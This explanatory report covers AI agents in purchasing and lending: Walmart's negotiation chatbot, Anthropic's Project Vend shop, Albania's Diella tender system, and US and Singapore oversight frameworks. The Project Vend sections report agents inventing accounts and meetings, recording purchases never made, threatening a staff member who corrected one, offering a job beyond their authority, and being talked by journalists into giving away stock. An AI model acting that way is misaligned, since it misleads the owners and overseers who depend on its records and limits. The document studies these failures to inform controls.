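| Lower prices | For some suppliers, a chance to sell more products or larger volumes |

Walmart's staff set the limits for its AI negotiator. Buyers and the managers responsible for each budget helped write the negotiation scenarios, which became structured scripts, and the legal team checked that the scripts and contracts met company policy. Most of the human judgement therefore went into approving the system before any supplier used it.

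However, a mistake in the limits can repeat in every contract. The software can run 2,000 negotiations at once, so if someone set one limit too generously and Walmart lost $200 on each contract, it would lose $400,000 in total. A company that uses such software should have a second person check the limits, then read the first few contracts before the rest go ahead.

### What the deals were worth

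The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the 89 suppliers in an average of 11 days. Walmart had estimated that the pilot would pay for itself if 20% agreed. The company saved an average of 1.5% on the spending it negotiated and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. Walmart then revised the scripts and expanded the system to the United States, Chile and South Africa. By late 2022, the chatbot had closed deals with 68% of the suppliers it approached, for an average saving of 3%. Better scripts may explain the larger saving, but the countries and suppliers had changed too.

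These figures cover only Walmart's side. A supplier that waits longer for its money gives Walmart trade credit. Suppose Walmart pays a $100,000 invoice after 35 days instead of 10. If Walmart borrows at 6% a year, the extra 25 days save it about $410. If the supplier borrows at 12%, they cost the supplier about $820. The supplier gains from the deal only if the longer notice is worth more to it than that $820.

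Suppliers seem to have reacted favourably, but the interviews covered only those that had reached a deal. Of those interviewed, 83% called the system easy to use and liked being able to make counteroffers and take their time. If all 57 suppliers with deals answered, that is about 47 suppliers, or 53% of those that took part. Several would still have preferred to negotiate face to face, and others disliked the wordy script and being unable to return to earlier steps.

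Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* relays a report that about 75% of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a person. Pactum now puts the figure at 82% for a Walmart campaign on payment terms. Some suppliers may hesitate to criticise a system that such a large customer has chosen.

Walmart still uses the software to negotiate payment terms and discounts, according to Procurement Magazine (2026), but the current scale of that use is less clear. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) cites Pactum's claim that Walmart has extended payment terms across thousands of suppliers. Pactum's own list of customer results includes more than 2,500 negotiations at the manufacturer Honeywell but no number for Walmart.

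Negotiating with existing suppliers is also much easier than choosing new ones. The software did not have to judge whether an unknown firm was genuine or could deliver, and it was not exposed to the biases that affected agents choosing among offers in simulated markets. If a negotiation failed, the old contract presumably stayed in place.

A contest open to new suppliers could also deter some of them. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, new suppliers often suspect that buyers use automated negotiations only to push existing suppliers to lower their prices.

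### A shop that sold below cost

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, opened a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. An agent nicknamed Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed it. According to the instructions Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, Claudius had to make a profit, would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and was not to order much more than it could store, which was about 10 products per slot in the machine and 30 of each product in the inventory.

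Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change prices and chat with customers. It could also email wholesalers, but Andon Labs received these emails and played the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

The agent was good at finding suppliers. When an employee asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. It was much worse at making money, as Anthropic reports:

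- A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.
- Employees began ordering tungsten cubes, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's steepest loss came from buying many metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid.
- It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees. After one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes, then offered them again within days.

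Claudius also invented facts. It told customers to send money to a payment account that did not exist. It made up a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" from Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to look for another restocking service. It later claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family.

If an AI agent in a purchasing department invented an account or agreement, money could go to the wrong place. Comparing an invoice with the order would not reveal the error if the agent had written the same false details in both, so the bank details and delivery records have to come from a source the agent cannot edit.

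### New tools and a supervising agent

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, for which Anthropic and Andon Labs changed the shop's model, tools and organisation. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It could see what it had paid for each item in stock, track orders and suppliers in a database, compare prices and delivery times in a web browser, and collect customers' money before ordering. A separate agent took over custom merchandise such as T-shirts.

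Weeks with losses largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic counts required procedures among the most effective changes. For example, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Its quotes then became more realistic, with higher prices and longer waits. But customers had also grown tired of pressing for discounts, which made the shop's job easier and may partly explain the improvement.

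The supervising agent, called Seymour Cash, was less useful. It set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits.

Counting only discounts would therefore be misleading. If a supervisor replaces 80 discounts of $2 with 20 refunds of $10, the shop saves $160 on discounts but loses $200 in refunds. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of Cash. Cash ran on the same underlying model as the agent it supervised and shared many of its weaknesses, so it was likely to accept that agent's mistakes. Approval from such a supervisor does not replace an independent review.

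Neither agent spotted a problem when an employee proposed fixing the price of onions for delivery in January. They were ready to agree on 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with each side compensating the other if the market price changed. Another employee then told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. At $260, the deal would have fallen under almost any spending cap. Claudius also offered an employee $10 an hour to work as a security guard, which was below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to hire anyone.

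Even in this phase, Claudius could not pay for anything directly, so it had to check with a person before buying. The improved results therefore came from an agent with a human in the loop. Anthropic does not report how often that person refused or changed a purchase, so it is impossible to tell how well the agent would have bought on its own.

Anthropic also let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the setups from both phases. The reporters persuaded the agent to give away its entire inventory, and the machine went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

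### Bigger shops and stranger orders

Andon Labs has since given agents broader mandates. In April 2026, it opened a San Francisco store managed by Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna's only instructions were to spend less than $100,000 and make a profit. Luna chose the stock and hired two people but failed to schedule anyone for opening day.

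By September, the store had $60,000 left, according to an SFGATE report that Slashdot quotes. That balance may not be a good measure of Luna's purchasing, because rent could explain most of the decline if the budget covers it. The lease costs $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), or $37,500 over five months.

Accounts also differ on how independent these agents are. In *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson, who says the company's businesses have no human decision-makers and doubts that people could run the vending machine much better. But the SFGATE reporter found that people still had to approve Luna's decisions, and Petersson told SFist's source that Andon Labs had helped with the lease and permits.

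The agent Mona ordered 120 eggs for a Stockholm café that Andon Labs opened, although the café has no stove. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches because the fresh ones kept spoiling (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). Both orders could have come from a reliable supplier at a good price. A finance officer who checked only the price and the budget would probably have approved both orders, but staff who knew the kitchen saw the mistakes at once.

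Another agent, Vendo, had to buy supplies for a conference while about 25 *Fortune* journalists tried to trick it. It rejected a forged letter authorising a request, but it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and bought everything the night before the event. Petersson said that such agents do well with a single task but struggle with a hundred at once. Testing it with one request at a time would not have revealed this problem.

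### What could explain the difference

The two mandates differed in more than their breadth.

| | Walmart's negotiator | Anthropic's shop |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Walmart had approved them | The agent searched for them |
| Possible terms | A set list of trade-offs | Almost anything that someone proposed |
| Information | Accurate records of payment terms | Web pages, messages and the agent's own notes |
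| Cost of failure | Probably no change to the old contract | Unsold stock or a sale below cost |
| Other party | Suppliers that wanted to keep a customer | Employees who enjoyed tricking the agent |

Fixed options prevent some errors. Walmart's software could not have agreed to the onion contract because its scripts had no option for one. Fixed options also let a company calculate its worst result in advance by assuming that the software makes every allowed concession and gets nothing in return.

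The shop's small budget limited the cost of its mistakes but did not improve its decisions. A cash limit can also fail to cover later obligations. Under the onion contract, for example, the shop would have owed another $260 if the market price had doubled.

Checked data probably helped in both cases. Walmart chose suppliers whose payment terms it knew accurately, and Claudius stopped making some of its worst pricing mistakes after it could see what its stock had cost. The effect of the model's ability is harder to assess, because Anthropic introduced newer models along with other tools and procedures. But Walmart's 2021 software followed structured scripts, so a narrow negotiation required far less general ability than Claude has. Better models may matter more under a broad mandate, where nobody can list the possible mistakes in advance.

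Neither case had a control group. Many of Walmart's small suppliers had never negotiated with a human buyer, so the savings do not show that software negotiates better than people. An email asking every supplier for a discount might have produced some of the same savings. Walmart could test this by randomly assigning similar suppliers to the chatbot, a buyer or an email, and counting those that refuse as well as those that agree. To separate the effect of the mandate from that of the model, an experimenter would have to run several models under both a narrow and a broad mandate, with the same suppliers and customers.

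### How much authority companies give agents

*How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) draws on more than six years of research at large companies and describes three stages of automation. In the first, the software drafts terms and flags risks while people negotiate. In the second, it can adjust prices or accept approved clauses within limits, but people make the critical decisions. The shipping company Maersk is at this stage, because an expert approves each final agreement. In the third, the software completes the deal. Walmart has reached this stage for some frequently bought, low-margin goods, letting AI negotiate their replenishment terms without human approval.

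None of their examples of full autonomy involves an agent that picks a new supplier and awards it a contract. They also do not estimate how many companies have reached each stage. In July 2026, PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* described companies as still working out how much authority to give the software. Some are further behind. The music retailer Guitar Center told Modern Retail in June that it still communicated with suppliers through traditional purchase orders and shipping notices.

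Sellers' figures make autonomy look more widespread. Pactum says more than 50 large companies run $55 billion of spending through its software, but this total does not show how much the software commits without approval. Pactum also says its customers set the limits and approvals themselves. According to Pactum's *Capture savings*, anything outside those limits goes to the customer's staff, much as a lender sends cases in its referral band to an analyst.

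Pactum says one of its customers, the utility company SUEZ, eliminated 80% of its manual reviews of purchase requests. That figure doesn't measure how many errors those reviews would have caught. SUEZ could estimate this by having buyers check a random sample of the requests that now skip manual review.

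## Albania's AI minister for public tenders

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI assistant called Diella minister for public procurement. He said it would manage and award all public tenders, which would then be "100% free of corruption", according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*. This mandate was far broader than that of Walmart's negotiator or Anthropic's shop. As of November 2026, there was no public evidence that Diella had decided any tenders.

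Prosecutors have charged the former director of the agency that built Diella in a tender-rigging case. The allegations show that people can manipulate much of a tender before and after bid scoring.

### What Diella does

Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online portal, where it helps people find and obtain documents. Its ministerial title is largely symbolic. Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) notes that the constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent adult citizens. Shehu's *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026) reports that Diella was still technically a chatbot in February 2026, and cites an IT expert who said there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker.

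Rama's statements also suggest that the procurement system does not exist yet. In March 2026, he set 2027 as the target for finishing the reform (NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama*, 2026). In May, he said local experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications, the World Bank had cleared them, and construction could begin (Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike*). In November, he said a procurement process run entirely by AI was complicated and work on it was continuing (24 Ore's *Rama*). He also announced a second system, Gjoni, which will join Diella and handle a range of procurement processes.

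Respekt's *Ministryně bez těla a bez emocí* says Diella already assesses public contracts. A *New York Times* report by Jakes, in *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*, cites German analysts who wrote in December 2025 that Diella had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. Both claims are hard to reconcile with Rama's account, in which nobody had begun to build the system by May 2026. Jakes herself wrote that Diella would "soon" be able to summarise bids.

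### The charges against the agency's former leaders

The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella and manages the government's digital infrastructure. In December 2025, a court placed its director and deputy director under house arrest. Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case* lists the charges as they stood in November 2026:

| Accused | Charges |
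|---|---|
| Mirlinda Karçanaj, former director, and Hava Delibashi, her deputy | Violating equal treatment in tenders, and participating in a structured criminal group |
| Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiri, businessmen whom prosecutors consider key figures | The same two charges, plus unlawful competition through violence, unlawful deprivation of liberty and money laundering |
| A former deputy director of the Tirana police | Unlawful competition through violence, and participating in the group |
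| Three other businessmen | Money laundering, and participating in the group |

As of August 2026, prosecutors had not indicted any of the AKSHI officials or company owners they had charged, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which relays an investigation by the journalism network OCCRP. In November, the prosecutors' investigation was still open. Delibashi had left house arrest in March, and Karçanaj had to report regularly to the prosecutors. Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. OCCRP says prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of taking kickbacks, although the charges Albeu lists against Karçanaj and Delibashi do not include bribery.

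If the charges are true, the people who controlled Diella's software had an interest in who won tenders. But the charges do not suggest that anyone tampered with the software, and the contract to develop it is not among the suspect tenders.

### The case for automation

The allegations also support the government's main argument that corruption enters through human discretion. If prosecutors are right, officials chose criteria that suited certain firms and disqualified cheaper ones. Rama gave a further reason in his interview with Jakes: "We are a country where we are all related." An official may find it hard to reject a cousin's company, but software that applies a published formula has no family ties. It can also treat a missing document the same way in every bid and record what it did.

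Belinda Balluku, then deputy prime minister, made a similar argument in 2023. She said that automatic checks of bidders' qualifications would reduce human influence, according to Tv Klan's *Tenderat, përmes inteligjencës artificiale*. In October 2026, prosecutors charged her with nine counts of violating equality in public tenders, among other offences, Albeu's *SPAK closes investigation into Belinda Balluku, files five criminal charges!* (2026) reports. Jakes, writing at an earlier stage of the case, reported that she denied any wrongdoing. A conviction would support her argument for reducing human influence on tenders.

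The government planned to automate more than the scoring. Its draft procurement strategy for 2024–2030 included calculating the maximum price, studying the market and drafting technical specifications in certified electronic systems, according to JavaNews' *Qeveria harton strategji të re për prokurimet publike*. Prosecutors allege abuse at some of these steps. However, software that estimates a fair price from past contracts will repeat any inflated prices in them.

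Rama says that a central purchasing body now runs tenders instead of the ministries. This gives ministers fewer chances to interfere, but one bad rule in the central system could affect purchases across the government.

### How people can rig a tender that software scores

Suppose that the scoring software is accurate and completely impartial. A corrupt official or bidder can still work on everything around it.

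Albanian officials ask several companies what a contract should cost and use the average as the maximum price, or ceiling, according to Tirana Times' *Secret tenders, violence and kidnappings, BIRN* (2025). The same companies then bid, so they gain from quoting high. If a job normally costs €100,000 and three firms quote €190,000, €200,000 and €210,000, the ceiling is €200,000. A bid of €190,000 is 5% below the ceiling but almost double the normal cost. Software that compares bids only with the ceiling and with each other would not detect the inflated price.

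**The criteria.** Prosecutors say that AKSHI required security clearances for work that involved no classified information, in order to limit competition. One such tender was for the Civil Aviation Authority, whose data were not classified. An invented tender shows how much a requirement like this can do. The software calculates

Score = price weight × 100 × (lowest qualifying price / bidder's price) + quality weight × quality score

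Firm A bids €180,000 and has a quality score of 90. Firm B bids €120,000 and scores 80. Firm C bids €150,000 and scores 85.

| Rules of the tender | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price 60%, quality 40% | 76 | 92 | 82 | B |
| Price 20%, quality 80% | 85.3 | 84 | 84 | A |
| Price 60%, quality 40%, and a clearance that only A holds | 96 | Excluded | Excluded | A |

The arithmetic is correct in every row. The needless clearance raises A's score from 76 to 96 because it leaves A's bid as the lowest. Someone who saw only the final score would think A had made an excellent offer.

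In a separate case, prosecutors have sent the mayor of Shkodër and six other officials to trial over a research contract at the state power company, which he used to run. The prosecutors allege abuse in calculating the maximum price, writing the terms of reference, setting the criteria and evaluating the bids (NOA's *SPAK dërgon për gjykim Benet Becin dhe gjashtë zyrtarë të tjerë* (2026)). An AI that scores bids would have replaced people only in the evaluation step.

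Tender documents can also be flawed without any crime. In September 2026, Albania cancelled a dialysis tender with a ceiling of 4.59 billion lek, roughly €50 million, because of significant errors or omissions in its documents. Albeu's *Anulohet tenderi 4.59 mld lekë për shërbimin e hemodializës në 5 qytete* reports that only one company had bid. A scorer would therefore have had no competing bids to compare.

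Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that firms will no longer gather documents for each bid, because Diella will manage a virtual file on each business. This should save firms work and make forged certificates harder to submit. But if someone deletes a valid certificate from a firm's file, the software will disqualify the firm even if it applies the rules correctly. Each bidder therefore needs to see its own file as it stood at the deadline, and a list of who changed what.

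Whoever maintains the software can change the model, its instructions or the data it reads. An instruction to favour "experience with similar government systems" could benefit the firms that won earlier rigged tenders, even though it sounds reasonable. An outside auditor should hold a copy of the software and its instructions from before the bids arrive, to detect later changes. The auditor also has to check the copy itself, because a biased instruction could have been there from the start.

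Prosecutors suspect that men kidnapped a competing businessman in August 2025 and threatened him until he withdrew his appeals against AKSHI tenders. Even a perfect record of the scoring does not help a bidder who is too afraid to use it in an appeal. Letting the review body continue a case after the complainant withdraws would make such threats less useful.

The usual safeguard is segregation of duties, which here extends to the people who maintain the software and those who hear complaints. If AKSHI buys its own equipment through a system it also maintains, those duties are not separate, even if the scoring formula is impartial.

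### What a losing bidder is owed

In Europe, a company has few rights to an explanation when an automated credit check turns it down, but more when it loses a public tender. Under EU procurement law, with which Albania is aligning its own, the buyer must publish the award criteria in advance, normally with their weights. If a losing bidder asks, the buyer must give it the reasons for the decision, the winner's name, and the relative advantages of the winning bid. The buyer must also wait before signing the contract, generally for at least ten days if it announces the result electronically, so that a losing bidder can challenge the award before an independent body.

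These rights do not depend on whether a person or a program scored the bids. To meet them, an AI award would need a record along these lines:

| The bidder's right | What the buyer has to record |
|---|---|
| Criteria published in advance | The criteria, weights and any minimum requirements, with the reason for each requirement; the software version and its instructions |
| Reasons for the result | Each bidder's score on every criterion, the part of the bid that the score relies on, and the exact ground for any disqualification |
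| An effective challenge | All bids as the system received them, every later change, and a copy of the software that the review body can run again |
| Someone who answers for the award | The name of the official who approved it and had the power to refuse |

The price score is easy to check with a calculator, but the quality score is harder to check, especially if a language model assigns it, because the reasons the model writes may not be what produced the score. The review body could run the same bids through the same version of the model several times. In the second row of the example, Firm A wins by 1.3 points. If its quality score moves up and down by three points between runs, chance may have decided the award, and the official should not present the written reasons as an explanation.

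The winning bid can also contain trade secrets, so a losing bidder cannot always see all of it. The review body should see everything, as a European court can when a credit bureau wants to keep its formula secret.

According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, Rama promised something close to this in November 2026, when he said that people would be able to audit the process manually and that losing bidders could check every page. This check will be more useful if bidders can make it before the buyer signs the contract. It also has to cover the reasons for the criteria, because Firms B and C in the last row of the example would find no mistake in the scoring.

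### Flagging tenders for auditors

Brazil uses software in public procurement but does not let it choose winners. The federal comptroller's office developed ALICE, a tool that reads newly published tender documents and alerts auditors to possible irregularities. The auditors decide which alerts to pursue, and public bodies have corrected, suspended or cancelled tenders after auditors followed up. This record is more useful than Diella's, but it does not show how much corruption ALICE prevented. Some of those tenders may have contained honest mistakes, and nobody knows how many rigged ones the tool missed.

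A flagging tool can be useful even if most of its alerts are wrong. Suppose 200 of 10,000 tenders are rigged, and a tool flags 80% of the rigged tenders and 5% of the others. It produces 160 correct alerts and 490 false ones. Auditors who read all 650 will see 160 rigged tenders, whereas 650 tenders picked at random would include about 13. A false alert takes some of an auditor's time and may cause a delay, while a wrong automatic award deprives a firm of the contract and may cost the public a lot of money.

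The larger advantage is that an auditor who reads a tender notice before the bids arrive can ask why a civil aviation contract needs a security clearance, and the buyer can remove the requirement while other firms can still compete. Unlike an AI minister within the government, the auditor also works for a different body than the buyer.

Company records could also contain warning signs. Tirana Times reports that Soft & Solution, a frequent AKSHI contractor owned by Beqiri, made almost €11 million in profit on nearly €18 million in revenue in 2024. Agasi's company declared a profit margin of 95.7% in its first four months. Prosecutors suspect it existed only on paper, to pass money from Soft & Solution to him. High profits do not prove a crime, but they are a good reason for an auditor to compare the contract price with what the work cost.

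A tool that reads only published notices would still have missed part of the alleged scheme. Prosecutors say AKSHI officials classified some tenders as secret to keep competitors out. Auditors with the right clearance would have to check those tenders, and the decision to classify them, separately.

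## How bank supervisors match human review to risk

Bank examiners check how a bank controls the people and software that decide loans, but do not decide loans themselves. Their role is similar to that of Brazil's auditors, who look for warning signs in tenders and leave the awards to others. On 4 November 2026, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. It announced the framework in its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026).

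President Trump's executive order of September 2026 replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The title uses the term in that sense, not to mean machines more intelligent than people, so the framework can cover an ordinary chatbot.

### What the April guidance left out

From 2011, US supervisors relied on joint guidance from the OCC and the Federal Reserve about the risks of bank models. The OCC's April 2026 bulletin withdrew that guidance, along with 1997 guidance on credit scoring. The new guidance defines "model" more narrowly and introduces a $30 billion asset threshold, according to Sullivan & Cromwell. It also gives banks more help deciding which models matter enough to need thorough checks.

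The new guidance excludes AI agents and generative AI, which produces text and other content. The stated reason is that both are "novel and rapidly evolving", as quoted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. In May, Orrick (2026) reported that the agencies planned to ask banks how they use such systems.

For more than six months, a bank that let an agent act on credit scores therefore had only general guidance on technology and suppliers to apply to the agent. The November framework addresses this gap. In a footnote, the OCC (2026) says the April principles still apply to conventional models. Both documents can apply to the same instant loan, with the April guidance covering the model that calculates the score and the November framework covering an agent that approves the loan and pays it out.

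### A guide for examiners, with no new requirements

The OCC's framework creates no new requirements, and the agency does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that the framework mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider.

An examiner cannot formally criticise a bank just for departing from it. Under rules in force since 2 November, an examiner can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding, only for an actual violation of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that poses a material financial risk, as Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) explains. A missing log would not be enough by itself, but if the bank cannot give refused applicants accurate reasons because it has no log, it may be breaking the law on adverse action notices.

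The OCC groups 16 subjects under six pillars. The questions in the last column are illustrations for an instant loan.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Question about an instant loan |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Can the agent only grant new loans, or also raise existing limits? |
| Risk | What happens if it is wrong | Can the bank get the money back, or reopen a refusal? |
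| Control | What prevents harmful or unauthorised actions | Does anything outside the agent enforce the loan limit? |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Who can pause payments on a Sunday? |
| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and recovers | Who decides applications while the agent is off? |
| Assurance | What shows that the controls still work | When did the bank last test the stop mechanism? |

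For the first pillar, the OCC suggests writing an agent's limits in terms that someone can test. An auditor can compare each logged action with a limit such as "may lend up to $5,000 to an existing customer, and may not change a customer's address", whereas "supports consumer lending" is too vague to check against.

An action outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. Suppose an agent that is not allowed to change suppliers switches to a cheaper one and saves $2,000. The saving does not excuse the breach, because the same control weakness could let the agent choose a fraudulent supplier next time.

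### Four tiers of risk

The OCC's main principle is that controls could tighten as the possible consequences of a failure grow. A simple agent that can move money may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. The table summarises the four illustrative tiers that Crowell & Moring reproduce.

| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly and with some autonomy; high impact; hard to reverse | Instant credit decisions, autonomous payments |
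| 2: High | Acts directly or strongly influences a decision; human on the loop | AI-assisted underwriting, messages an agent sends to customers |
| 3: Moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve; reversible | Summaries for credit memoranda |
| 4: Low | Takes no direct action and has no access to customer or financial data | General office tools |

Instant credit decisions are in the top tier because they combine several of these features. The software acts before anyone has read the file, and the bank cannot easily recover money that a borrower has spent. A refusal can also be hard to undo, because an applicant who wins an appeal two weeks later may have lost the car or flat she wanted to pay for.

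One factor in the OCC's method is whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough to meet legal duties such as adverse action notices, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). A language model would do badly on this factor if its written reasons differed from what actually produced its output.

Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the OCC sets no mandatory scoring formula and no fixed controls for each tier. A Tier 1 system does not automatically need a person to approve every action.

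The tiers have a weakness because they depend partly on human review. A bank can place a tool in Tier 3 because a person must approve its output. If that person approves everything without reading it, the tool makes the decision in practice, and Tier 3 is too low. Crowell & Moring therefore advises banks to keep records of approvals and interventions to support the classification.

A tool can also move to a higher tier because a bank uses it differently, even if nobody changes its software. The tool that first summarised accounts for credit memoranda and later shaped a bank's risk ratings would have started in Tier 3 and moved to Tier 2. The OCC suggests another review when a bank starts using an internal research tool for decisions.

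### When a reviewer only clicks "approve"

The OCC warns against reducing the human role to "a nominal click". According to the National Law Review, a reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject, change or stop what the system is doing. The EU's AI Act sets similar conditions, but in the United States they are considerations for examiners, not duties of the bank.

Capacity is the easiest of the four to check. Suppose a bank receives 1,200 applications a day for instant loans, and a proper review takes 20 minutes. Reviewing every application would take 400 hours a day, or about 57 analysts working seven hours each. If the bank employs only six, each has about two minutes per file, roughly the same as the clerk in the European example who signed 240 refusals a day.

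A human on the loop also needs time to intervene. If the agent pays out a loan 30 seconds after approving it and an analyst needs five minutes to understand an alert, she cannot stop that payment, only later ones. The bank could delay payment on unusual loans by an hour, which would give her enough time and still leave most customers with an instant decision.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists the number of decisions among the factors that can determine how closely people should be involved, along with consequences, autonomy and reversibility. When a system makes more decisions, one repeated mistake can do more damage, but reviewers have less time for each decision.

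The OCC used AI to prepare the framework and states that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. If a bank's file contained the same statement, an examiner would want to know what the reviewer had checked.

### Checking an action before the agent takes it

Singapore's *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (July 2026) deals with the moment when a running agent proposes an action. Something other than the agent then has to determine whether the action is authorised, send it to a person if necessary, and record what happened.

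1. **Proposal.** An agent wants to lend $6,000 to an applicant with a high score. It cannot pay out money itself, so it sends a request with the applicant, amount, interest rate and bank account.
2. **Authorisation.** A separate program confirms which agent sent the request and compares it with the agent's mandate. The agent may lend only $5,000 without approval, so the program holds the request.
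3. **Escalation.** An analyst sees the application, the score and the limit that the request exceeded. She calls the applicant about a recent change of job and approves $5,500.
4. **Recording.** The program pays exactly $5,500, once, to the account in the request. It records the proposal, the rule that stopped it, what the analyst saw, and what she decided.

If the agent changed the bank account after the analyst approved the loan, the program would treat the change as a new request. Otherwise her approval could release money to an account she had never seen.

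A hidden instruction in a document cannot change a limit in a program that never reads the document. But the program also cannot detect a forged payslip, so it allows a $4,000 loan based on one because the loan is within the mandate.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed broader guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. Under the proposal, a financial institution would judge each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it. Reliance serves much the same purpose as autonomy in the OCC's tiers. A model would need closer attention if the bank followed its output automatically than if an analyst used it as one of several sources.

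### Two applications

The next table applies these ideas to an agent that grants instant consumer loans and another that renews a bank's software contracts. It is an illustration, not official advice, and all the amounts are invented.

| | Instant consumer loan | Software renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Lend up to $5,000 to existing customers, at rates from a fixed table | Renew listed contracts for one year on the same terms |
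| Approval threshold | An analyst decides scores from 640 to 680, contradictory files and larger loans | A buyer approves price rises above 3%, new terms and total commitments above $10,000 |
| Segregation of duties | Risk staff set the limits, the agent proposes the loan, and a separate system pays | The department using the software confirms the need, the agent proposes, and accounts pays |
| Log | Data, model version, score, reasons, reviewer's changes, later payments | Old and new terms, usage, all quotes, text the agent read, approver |
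| Stop mechanism | Payments pause when approvals rise abnormally; duty staff can also stop them | Any buyer can withdraw the agent's permission to sign |
| Fallback | Analysts take over, and the bank tells applicants how long they will wait | A named employee takes over, with a list of notice dates |
| Bought-in AI | The bank answers for every decision and can test or switch off the provider's model | The same, and a person decides on any contract with the agent's own provider |

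#### Limits that cover the whole commitment

An approval threshold should apply to everything the bank commits to. Suppose a supplier offers to keep its price at $9,000 for the first year if the bank signs for three years, with a 10% increase in each of the next two. The agent might see a price below $10,000 and no increase. The full commitment is

$9,000 + $9,900 + $10,890 = $29,790

This is almost three times the threshold, so a buyer should decide. The agent also needs a limit on its total monthly spending, to prevent a repeat of the forty overpriced orders described in the first section.

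#### Setting a stop mechanism

A system can do the wrong thing without crashing, so an alarm that detects only crashes is not enough. According to Greenberg Traurig, the controls the OCC mentions for agents include rate limits, which cap the number of actions in a period, and circuit breakers, which halt the system automatically when something looks abnormal.

Suppose the loan agent handles 200 applications in a busy hour and normally approves 60% of them, or 120. If the applications are independent, the standard deviation is

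√(200 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 7

A circuit breaker set at 145 approvals an hour is more than three standard deviations above normal, so chance would rarely trigger it. If each loan is at most $5,000, the agent can lend no more than $725,000 in that hour before it stops. A real bank would set different thresholds for quiet hours and days of unusual demand. It would also set a minimum number of approvals, because an agent that suddenly refuses almost everyone harms applicants without causing the bank a visible loss.

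#### Stopping is not always safe

Applications wait when the loan agent stops, but if the renewal agent stops, some contracts may renew automatically because nobody gave notice in time. The employee who takes over renewals therefore needs the notice dates stored somewhere that does not depend on the agent.

A fallback can also fail if it relies on the same outside model as the agent, because one outage can stop both. Greenberg Traurig warns that a bank may depend on a "fourth-party" AI provider without knowing it, because many software firms build their products on another company's model.

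Legal 500 reports that the OCC suggests identifying everyone affected by a failure, assessing the harm to each person, and independently verifying that the bank has put things right. The log in the table lets the bank look up every loan decision made using a faulty model version, instead of relying mostly on complaints to find affected customers.

#### Who answers for bought-in AI

A bank generally remains responsible for managing an AI system's risks even if it buys the system or has another company run it. The bank therefore needs enough control over the provider to meet that responsibility. The National Law Review's list of points to consider includes advance notice of important model changes and the right to test, restrict or terminate the service.

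Notice of model updates matters because even a routine one can move an applicant across the cut-off, as Han found. The bank should be able to run old applications through the new version before it goes live, and keep using the old version if the results look wrong.

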